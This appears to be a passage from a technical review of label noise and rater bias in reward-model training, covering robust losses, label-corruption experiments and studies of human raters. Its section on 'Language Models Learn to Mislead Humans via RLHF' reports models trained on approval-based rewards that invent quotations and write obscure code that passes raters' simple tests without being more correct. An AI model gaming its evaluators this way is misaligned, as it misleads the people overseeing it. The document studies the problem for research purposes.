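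A reward model cannot distinguish these cases using votes alone. Xing proves that, given suitable leans, any set of true values is compatible with any set of choice probabilities. An even split on the vaccine pair could mean that the answers are equally good, that nobody noticed the difference in quality, or that a liking for polish exactly offset that difference. More votes would measure the split more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

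Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay close attention when they compare B with C but little when they compare either with A. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because A wins only narrowly, while B beats C by a wide margin.

Such patterns should appear in real votes as cycles that no single set of scores can fit. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 Chatbot Arena models, Xing found that cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and pooling different prompts and voters can also produce cycles, so this is weak evidence for uneven attention.

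### When a shared bias outweighs the sample size

If a developer estimates a quantity from n independent labels, a bias that all raters share puts a floor under the expected squared error:

squared error = bias² + variance / n

If each label counts as +1 when the more polished response wins and −1 when it loses, a label's variance is about 1 near an even split. A bias of 0.1 then means raters choose the polished response 5 percentage points too often.

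Suppose unverified labels have a bias of 0.1, verified labels have none, both have a variance of 1, and a verified label costs 10 times as much as an unverified one. A budget that buys n unverified labels gives an expected squared error of 0.01 + 1/n. The same budget buys n/10 verified labels, which give an error of 10/n. The two errors are equal when 9/n = 0.01, so n = 900.

| Unverified labels the budget buys | Verified labels it buys instead | Squared error, unverified | Squared error, verified |
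|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Unverified labels work better below 900 because there are more of them. Above that, verified labels work better, and adding more unverified labels barely helps. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found the same pattern in experiments, with cheap labels best at small budgets and good labels best at large ones.

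With equal variances and unbiased verified labels, the crossover is at

n = (cost ratio − 1) / bias²

Halving the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the crossover from 900 to 3,600 unverified labels, while keeping the bias at 0.1 and cutting the cost ratio to 4 lowers it to 300. If verification removes only half of the original bias, the crossover rises from 900 to 1,200, and the remaining bias leaves some error that adding more verified labels can't remove.

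The figure of 900 applies to a single quantity, but a reward model learns many weights from the same labels. If it learns 100 equally uncertain weights and the squared biases still add up to 0.01, the crossover rises to 90,000. A larger model may therefore need more data before bias becomes the main problem, unless the number of biased weights grows too. It is also possible to buy both types of label, since some estimators use a verified subset to correct the unverified labels.

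Developers can easily miss this floor. Xing shows that a constant preference for a format fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A reward model that has learned such a bias predicts new votes from the same raters well, because those votes contain the same bias, so testing on held-out unverified labels will not reveal it.

### Training losses that correct for errors

A developer can also change the training loss instead of the labels. The best-known correction comes from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, but the correction works for reward models too. If L is the usual loss for a label and L_reversed is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

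((1 − e) × L − e × L_reversed) / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. For example, if the model scores the truly better response 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With a flip rate of e = 25%, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81, and their weighted average is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31.

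The correction removes the distortion but does not restore the lost information. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan estimate that training still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples as it would with clean labels, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. At e = 40%, that is 25 times as many. In one test, they flipped 40% of the labels on generated film reviews, trained a reward model and used it to train a policy. The policy's average gold reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. They had excluded close pairs and flipped the labels at random.

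The formula requires a value for e, which its authors suggest tuning by cross-validation. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) instead estimates e with a model of the flips and tests that model on held-out comparisons, because testing on the training data makes e look too low. The estimate works only if e is below 50%. Reversing all the reward scores and replacing e with 1 − e predicts exactly the same labels, so the data cannot rule out that raters are usually wrong.

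Symmetric losses avoid the need to know e. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K, where z is the score difference in favour of the chosen response. Averaged over random flips, such a loss becomes

(1 − e) × ℓ(z) + e × ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) × ℓ(z) + e × K

Flips therefore rescale the loss and add a constant, but leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. The scores rank responses correctly, but the sizes of the differences between them are no longer meaningful. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes, because it weighs reward against the KL penalty.

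With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ordinary logistic loss also preserves the order under random flips, since q is above 50% whenever p is. A symmetric loss can therefore rank better only when the data or the model is limited. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the better response. Without flips, the model trained with the logistic loss ranked 90% of test pairs correctly, and the model trained with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, ranked 91% correctly. With 40% of the labels flipped, they ranked 58% and 69% correctly. The logistic model had probably memorised many of the wrong labels over its hundred passes through the data.

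Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that requires only an upper estimate of e. Apart from a constant, it is −log q, where q is computed from the model's p and the assumed e. The ordinary loss responds most strongly to labels that strongly contradict the model, whereas this one nearly ignores them. They prove that setting e too high does no harm, but they assume that clean labels always favour the same response. When clean labels are divided, setting e too high can make a moderate preference look strong. For example, if 70% of clean labels favour A and none are flipped, a developer who assumes e = 20% will infer a preference of (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 83%.

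In their tests, the reward model chose the best of 20 summaries, and GPT-5 compared that summary with the starting model's usual output. When the team flipped 40% of the labels, the chosen summary from one model won 77.5% of the time with the new loss, against 69.1% with the ordinary loss and 68.6% with division by 1 − 2e. On the original labels of two datasets, the new loss beat the ordinary one by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The smaller gains may mean the original labels contain fewer errors, or errors that the loss cannot correct.

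Deleting the wrong labels is no easier than correcting for them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers someone who knows the true scores and must decide from one label whether it was flipped. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the best possible decision is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true score difference. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 50% for a tie. The paper guarantees finding every flip only if the score difference on every pair is somewhat larger than the natural logarithm of the number of labels, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 labels.

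All these corrections work only if the content of the responses does not influence errors, or at least if the error rate is below 50% for every pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues allow the rate to vary between pairs within that limit, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real raters make more errors than their theory assumes when responses are similar. Correcting for random flips can strengthen a bias that raters share. If 70% of quick raters choose the wrong answer to the vaccine question, correcting for 20% random flips gives an estimate that 83% of clean labels would favour that answer.

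## Experiments that corrupt preference labels on purpose

In theory, random label errors make a dataset less informative without changing which responses it favours. Researchers test this by reversing a known share of labels that they treat as correct and training on the result. These experiments are the main evidence for the common view that reward models tolerate noise. They support that view for random errors when researchers measure pairwise accuracy. The support is weaker when researchers measure the quality of the responses that a reward model selects, and the limited evidence on errors that depend on content contradicts the view.

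### Two experiments from 2024

Gao and colleagues used a language model with 770 million parameters to write summaries of Reddit posts and replies in dialogues. It generated eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and a label counted as wrong if it favored the response with the lower gold reward. They then trained the language model with DPO on labels with error rates from 5 to 50% and measured how often its responses earned a higher gold reward than those it wrote before DPO.

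Below 30% noise, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half the time, and training did harm only at 50%. This pattern fits the (1 − 2e)² rule. If the team used all 93,000 training prompts for the summaries, they had about 370,000 pairs, equivalent to up to 60,000 clean pairs at 30% noise but only 3,700 at 45%. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes increased it.

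Sun and colleagues varied the quality and quantity of labels separately. In one series of experiments, they trained reward models on 40,000 labels with error rates from 5 to 38%. In the other, they kept the raters' simulated skill constant and used 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Each reward model then chose the best of 500 responses, and a public reward model supplied the gold reward.

They compared the Bradley-Terry model with a classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. The Bradley-Terry model selected better responses when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier's performance fell less as errors increased, and it did better than the Bradley-Terry model at every dataset size in the second series. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends partly on the training method, which costs far less to change than the labels. They also plotted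 results for combinations of label quality and quantity, but did not calculate how many noisy labels replace a clean one.

### Accuracy, margin and selection

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the damage to the same reward models in three ways. Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF at random and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

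The first measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the rater's chosen response gets the higher score. For the smaller model, this started at about 67% and fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the labels were reversed. A developer training on a single dataset would hardly notice this drop, because they would have no model trained on clean labels for comparison.

The second measure is the margin, the average score difference between the chosen and the rejected response. On a curve that Wu fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were wrong. The share of test pairs that the smaller model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero at 50% corruption, but confident mistakes did not increase.

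Label noise can shrink a reward model's margins without making its ranking worse. If 90% of clean labels favour one response, the Bradley-Terry score difference is 2.2. Randomly flipping 19% of the labels lowers that share to 75% and the difference to 1.1, even with unlimited data and a perfect ranking. If all differences shrink by the same factor, best-of-N selection does not change. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling τ, the weight on the KL penalty, and a developer can correct for it by lowering τ or rescaling the scores.

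The quality of selected responses matters most to a developer, and accuracy is a poor guide to it. Accuracy averages over all pairs, while selection depends on the few candidates with the highest scores. Suppose scores and gold rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

and best-of-N selection achieves a share ρ of the gain that perfect scores would bring. Applied to the smaller model, these formulas give the estimates in the last column:

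| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Estimated share of the clean model's best-of-N gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 87% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 76% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0% |

When 30% of the labels are corrupted, a fall in accuracy that looks negligible could reduce the gain from selection by about a quarter. The estimates are rough because real scores are not exactly normally distributed.

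Wu also directly tested how well the corrupted reward models select responses. Another language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model chose among them, and the model trained on the original labels supplied the gold reward. The gain in gold reward shrank as corruption increased, from 0.335 for the clean model to about zero at 50%. Neither endpoint is very informative, because the clean model also supplied the gold reward, and a model trained on random labels should select no better than chance. A more useful finding is that every reward model's own scores for the selected responses rose with the number of responses to choose from, even at 50% corruption. The highest of 64 scores is nearly always above the highest of four, whatever the scores measure, so a rising reward is not evidence that the responses are improving.

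Policy training shows a similar gap between accuracy and quality. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares policies trained with ordinary DPO on partly reversed labels against a policy trained on the original labels, using a separate reward model as judge. The policies trained on reversed labels had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of the labels reversed and 34.5% with 30% reversed, where 50% would mean equal quality. Their accuracy on clean pairs fell only slightly. This is a harder test than the one Gao and colleagues used, because a policy can beat its starting model and still be much worse than it would have been with better labels.

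### Random flips and the preference for length

Random errors in the labels can lead to systematic errors in the scores. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of them reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. Reversing 50% made the labels random, but the reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, reached 0.39, while the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 because the scores were nearly identical.

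Labels reversed at a rate of 50% contain no real information about length, so the model's bias towards length probably came from its starting weights or architecture. A similar effect may explain the rise at lower rates. If noise weakens what the model learns about quality but leaves its initial bias towards length unchanged, length accounts for more of the score. With enough data the labels should outweigh this bias, but one pass through 160,800 pairs was not enough at 30% corruption.

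Buying labels with purely random errors therefore lowers precision and also tends to make best-of-N selection pick long responses, even if the raters have no preference for length. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting more labels.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also compared two ways of choosing which 30% of the labels to reverse. Reversing the labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model after the small-margin reversals, 23% after the large-margin reversals, and 20% after random reversals at the same rate.

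This result is surprising because labels on close pairs should be nearly coin flips, so reversing them should do little harm. If 55% of the original labels on close pairs favour the response with the higher true score, reversing them lowers that to 45%. On clear pairs, a reversal might lower it from 90% to 10%. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing disproportionately to training, but under the ordinary loss a reversed label on a clear pair pushes the model harder than one on a close pair. The paper doesn't specify which model's margins separated close pairs from clear ones. This experiment alone isn't enough reason for a developer to concentrate verification on close pairs.

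Gao and colleagues found no such difference. One of their simulated raters made most of its errors on pairs with similar gold rewards, and it did about as much harm as a rater with the same overall error rate whose errors were spread evenly. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Gao's rater labeled the closest pairs almost at random, whereas Wu reversed the label on every one of them.

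When errors cluster on close pairs, a developer may be able to discard those pairs instead of checking them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which the gold reward implied a clear preference, which removed more than half of the data at one setting. This filtering consistently improved the resulting policies when errors clustered on close pairs. It did not help when errors were spread evenly, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. The strictest filter made policies worse under every type of noise because too few pairs remained.

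These results probably overstate what a developer could achieve, because the filter used the same gold reward that later scored the policies. A filter based on an ordinary reward model would miss some of the worst errors. Such a model might score the polished 72-hour answer in the vaccine example much higher, and the filter would then keep the wrong label.

Another option is to give raters pairs that differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater chooses the better response with probability σ(β × Δr), where β is the rater's skill and Δr is the difference in true reward. In an example with normally distributed rewards, doubling either the rater's skill or the spread of the rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. To test extreme cases, they ranked ten responses per prompt by gold reward. Reward models trained on pairs of middle-ranked responses often failed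 to improve selection, while those trained on pairs of the best and worst responses worked much better.

A developer has no gold reward for choosing such pairs, but can compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. In the team's experiments, comparing across prompts improved selection most when responses to the same prompt were similar. It doesn't help when a rater overlooks a factual error. In the vaccine pair, for example, the responses already differ greatly in quality, but the rater cannot see the difference.

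### A third of 300,000 labels

In the September 2026 scaling study by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the team trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Of the 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, mostly on close pairs.

The gain in gold reward followed the same square-root-logarithmic trend with and without noise. For the smallest reward model under best-of-N selection, R² was 0.992 without noise and 0.951 with it. This 4% drop does not mean that quality fell by 4%, because R² measures how closely the gains follow the trend, not how large they are. A curve half as high could fit equally well.

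Suppose the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of clean comparisons, and a noisy label is worth a sixth of a clean one. Then 300,000 noisy labels are worth 50,000 clean ones, and the gain is only 7% lower than with 300,000 clean labels. With 30,000 clean labels, it would be only 10% lower. Because the gain grows so slowly with M, neither random errors nor a smaller dataset reduces it much. A developer therefore has no strong reason to prefer 300,000 unverified labels to 30,000 verified ones, and a modest shared bias could outweigh the remaining difference.

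For each dataset size, the study also reports the best result over all values of N, as measured by the gold reward. A developer without a gold reward might choose too large or too small an N and would then get a worse result than the curve shows.

### Ratings that move by one level

Some datasets record both which response is better and by how much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on one such dataset, HelpSteer2, whose ratings run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the ratings in two ways and tested the model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences. The model scored 84.3% without added noise.

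In the first test, called "systematic shift noise", each affected rating moved one level up or down. The scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every rating had moved. The experiment does not test the paper's conclusion that the method absorbs systematic biases, because the direction of each move was random and the shifts largely cancelled out. A move of one level also cannot reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. A test of systematic error would have moved every rating towards, for example, the longer response.

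In the second test, a random rating replaced the original one. Of the seven rating levels, three favour each response and one is a tie, so a random rating reverses an existing preference with probability 3/7. The table converts the corruption rate into the share of reversed preferences.

| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench average | Difficult chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% |
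| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% |

Accuracy fell further here than in Wu's experiment at similar rates of reversal, perhaps because HelpSteer2 has only about 8,700 training examples. It fell more on difficult chat prompts than on ordinary ones, where the model still scored 87.2% with 75% of the ratings replaced. An average over mostly easy pairs can hide damage on the difficult ones. Small differences also mean little, because results seem to vary a good deal between training runs. The reasoning score, for example, was higher with three quarters of the ratings replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

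### What counts as a clean label

All these experiments start from labels assumed to be correct. Those on HH-RLHF use the original human labels, although researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of pairs. Wu infers from this that 10 to 15% of the labels were already wrong, but that estimate may be too low. If researchers and raters erred independently and equally often, each group would have to be wrong on nearly 25% of pairs to produce 63% agreement, though this figure would be lower if some disagreements were differences in taste.

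Flipping labels at random adds fewer errors than the flip rate suggests, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If 25% of the labels are wrong at first, flipping 10% at random raises the error rate to 30%, and flipping 30% raises it to 40%. Verification would lower the error rate from 25% towards zero, and an experiment that only adds noise to human labels cannot measure that improvement directly.

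*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses a loss that gives less weight to suspicious labels. Policies trained with this loss on data with 10 to 30% added flips won 53 to 55% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on the original labels, so the original labels do not set an upper limit on quality. Since the added flips cannot have improved the labels, the new loss either discounts errors that were already there or trains better policies for some other reason.

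Researchers who use a reward model as the gold standard know which labels contradict it, but not which labels are true. Gao and colleagues trained their gold reward model on human preferences, so it may have learned the raters' biases. If it scored the 72-hour answer in the vaccine example higher than the 12-hour one, the quick reader's label would count as clean and the verified label as noise. A policy that learned to write answers like the 72-hour one would then earn a higher gold reward. These experiments can measure the harm from disagreeing with the gold reward model, but not the harm from errors it shares with the raters.

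### Errors that depend on content

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type does not. They tested three types: flips at a constant rate, flips that become more likely as the gold rewards get closer, and flips that result from adding a random number to each response's gold reward. None of these systematically favours one kind of response. Even if the random numbers average above zero, they raise both responses' rewards by the same amount on average, which cancels out in the comparison. A bias towards polish would not cancel out, because it would raise only the polished response's score.

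*When Human Preferences Flip* makes label flips depend on content, but it still assumes that a rater first forms a judgement according to the Bradley-Terry model and that something such as distraction or tampering then changes the label. This doesn't describe the rater who read the vaccine pair quickly and never formed a correct judgement in the first place.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of random and content-dependent flips. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on HH-RLHF with labels reversed either at random or to favour shorter responses. The three training methods were ordinary DPO; Dr. DPO, a variant meant to withstand noise; and GAPO, the paper's own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is sensitive to small changes in the model. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the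 original labels.

| Method | 10% reversed at random | 10% reversed by length | 20% reversed at random | 20% reversed by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| GAPO | 1.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 8.5 |

Reversing labels by length did nearly three times as much damage as reversing the same number at random in the mildest case, and far more in most others. The exact ratios are unreliable, since ordinary DPO did slightly better with 20% of the labels reversed by length than with 10%, but reversals by length did more damage than random ones for all three methods. With 40% of the labels reversed by length, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing and well below ordinary DPO's 52.0%. A method that resists random errors can therefore do worse than no correction when the errors are systematic.

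The effect of reversing labels depends heavily on the direction of the reversals. Suppose the longer response wins in 55% of the original labels. Reversing 10% of all labels at random lowers this share to 54%. Reversing the same number only in pairs where the longer response won raises the label error rate equally but lowers the share to 45%, so the data now favour shorter responses.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real raters, partly because the added bias favoured short responses. The original labels appear to favour longer responses slightly, since Wu's clean reward model did. The added bias therefore conflicts with test labels from the same dataset, and measured accuracy falls sharply. If the reversals had favoured long responses instead, the test labels would have shared some of the bias, and the same amount of corruption could have looked much less harmful.

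## Studies of human raters: which errors average out and which do not

Experiments that use a program to flip labels can show how much harm a shared bias does, but not whether real raters have one. Studies of people suggest that they do, since raters tend to miss false claims in responses that sound confident or argue well. Checking the claims would remove most of these errors, but collecting more quick labels would not. Raters are also inattentive, inconsistent and different from one another, and for those problems collecting more quick labels often helps more than checking claims.

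### Assertive responses hide factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 responses for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. The researchers carefully annotated 300 of those responses as a standard of comparison. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

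| Instruction to the model | Responses in which crowdworkers reported factual errors | Responses in which the researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

According to the researchers' annotations, assertive responses are the least accurate, but a developer who relied on the crowd would conclude that they are the most accurate. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 faulty responses out of 48 cautious ones and 14 out of 57 assertive ones, so the rise in actual errors could be due to chance. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But chance can hardly explain the gap between the crowd's 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

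Telling raters to check facts doesn't make their labels verified. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they were not careless, passing over 97% of the attention checks in a first experiment with a similar set-up. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, at a median of over £13 an hour across the experiments, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

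Majority voting can make this worse. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four crowdworkers' answers and counted a tie as half an error. If each crowdworker independently notices a given error 30% of the time, this rule records only 22% of the errors. Counting an error whenever any of the four reports it would catch 76%, with more false alarms. It would still miss an error if the same confident tone misled all four.

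Raters can also find an error but give it little weight. In a model that predicted overall quality scores from the reported errors, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. But the overall scores of crowdworkers who had just searched for errors depended more on errors than other people's scores did. Asking raters to check for errors before they choose may therefore change how much weight they give errors, as well as which ones they notice.

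The models in this study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, date from 2023, and current models make different mistakes. Two newer studies have similar results. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine, shown with indicators of high or low confidence. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, and so did being correct. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The indicators were part of the interface, so the study doesn't test the effect of an assertive writing style.

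*Trust Me on This* (2026) is closer to preference labelling, because participants compared two responses, one of which was objectively better. Many preferred the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Some may have had good reason to value those qualities, but the researchers had asked about trust, which they define as belief that the information is credible and correct.

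### Raters with three minutes and programmers with ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after the model is trained on rewards that imitate human approval. They recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

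The team used two rewards for the questions, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming tasks, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, training raised people's approval of the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct.

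The table gives results before and after training. A false approval is a wrong answer that the rater accepts, counted only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The majority figures are calculated by assuming three independent raters and the same false-approval rate for every answer.

| Task and reward | Rater error | False approvals | False approvals by a majority of three | Raters who got worse |
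|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 37% to 72% | 71% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 45% to 79% | 76% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 21% to 47% | 90% |

Before training, taking the majority vote of three programmers would have removed more than a quarter of the false approvals. After training, it would have removed almost none, and for the questions it would have added some. In practice, raters probably wrongly approve the same answers, which would bring the majority's false approval rate closer to a single rater's, so the extra labels would do less harm but still wouldn't help.

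Lower effort does not explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, which were more varied. They earned up to $9 for a correct judgement and as little as $1 for a wrong one.

### Partial checks that wrong answers pass

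The programmers checked the code by running it. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a programmer wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the programmer tried but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the programmers had to rely more on tests.

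A rater who runs three simple tests has verified only that the program handles three simple cases. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit, and running such a suite would have caught these errors. Checks also reveal less when the model has been trained to pass similar ones. The reward in this experiment was a pair of simple tests, so the programmers' tests were similar to those the model had been trained to pass.

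The same problem arises in the questions, where the evidence is written. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. The trained model sometimes invented quotations and statistics, and raters found its inventions more convincing than the original model's. Searching the passage for the quoted words would expose an invented quotation within seconds, but not a real one taken out of context, which the models also used. In the vaccine pair, response A passes the same quick check, and a rater would catch the error only by reading far enough to see that the 72-hour figure applies to a cooled box.

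More time with the same passage appears to solve most of this. The researchers took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who judged the questions without a time limit. But those people did not read the model's misleading arguments, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much raters would gain from unlimited time.

### The failed replication

It is much less certain whether ordinary training produces such misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. As a result, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding plausible.

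After they fixed both problems and switched to a newer base model, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. They tested only this one setting. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since people in a hurry can't check long texts either.

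Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its results still show that persuasive wrong answers mislead people who are short of time, but not how often normal training produces such answers. Both sets of models are also old and small by current standards. The original questions used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Raters may do better or worse with current models, whose errors are rarer but may be harder to notice.

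### Fluent reasons for choices nobody made

A developer might ask raters to justify each choice in writing, hoping this makes them check. Wu tested whether such justifications reflect the choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a page showed the selected response by itself and asked why it was better. Four of these times, it secretly showed the rejected response instead.

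Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86 to 94%), and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four. Their justifications after unnoticed swaps were as long as those for choices they had actually made, and took as long to write. One participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised this as specific and accurate.

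The 91% is not a label error rate. The swap happened after participants had chosen, when they could no longer see the two responses side by side. Some may have noticed it and assumed the website was faulty. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications matched the response the participant had originally chosen. The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly and can easily give fluent reasons for choices they did not make, but it does not show that their original choices were wrong.

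A written reason therefore gives a buyer of verified labels weak evidence that the rater checked the response. Better evidence is something the rater cannot produce from the response alone, such as the sentence in the storage guide that gives the 12-hour limit. Checking would also have settled the Lucifer pair, since encyclopedias explain the name.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If both groups err at random and at the same rate e, the value of each label relative to a clean one is (1 − 2e)², which equals twice the agreement rate minus one. That is 0.12 on close pairs, so a developer needs about eight labels to match one clean label. Random errors average out with more labels, and collecting more is the cheaper option if a clean label costs over eight times as much as an unverified one. But if participants disagreed because their tastes differ, these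 pairs have no single correct label to buy.

### Inconsistent ratings that lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that 57% of these exchanges gave no basis for a preference. For example, one annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to switch between reasonable standards, such as treating a neutral answer about a celebrity first as balanced and then as evasive. Most of the rest looked like misreadings.

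In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Looking up the technical terms might have prevented that inconsistency, but no source could have settled how good the reply to "Hello" was.

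These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The team therefore argues that unstable answers can't be treated as symmetrical noise, because they bias the result.

Part of this lean may come from the scale. Suppose attentive raters put a prompt at 80. A rater who agrees with them about harm but answers at random across the whole scale half of the time will average 65. Similarly, a rater who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, so bias need not explain the full 18.6%.

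The result also does not transfer well from ratings to comparisons, because random choices in comparisons only pull the vote towards a tie. For preference labels, it is more worrying when wording or order pushes many raters towards the same response. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that inconsistency varied with wording and type of content, so inattention probably does not fully explain it. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

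### Differences that are not errors

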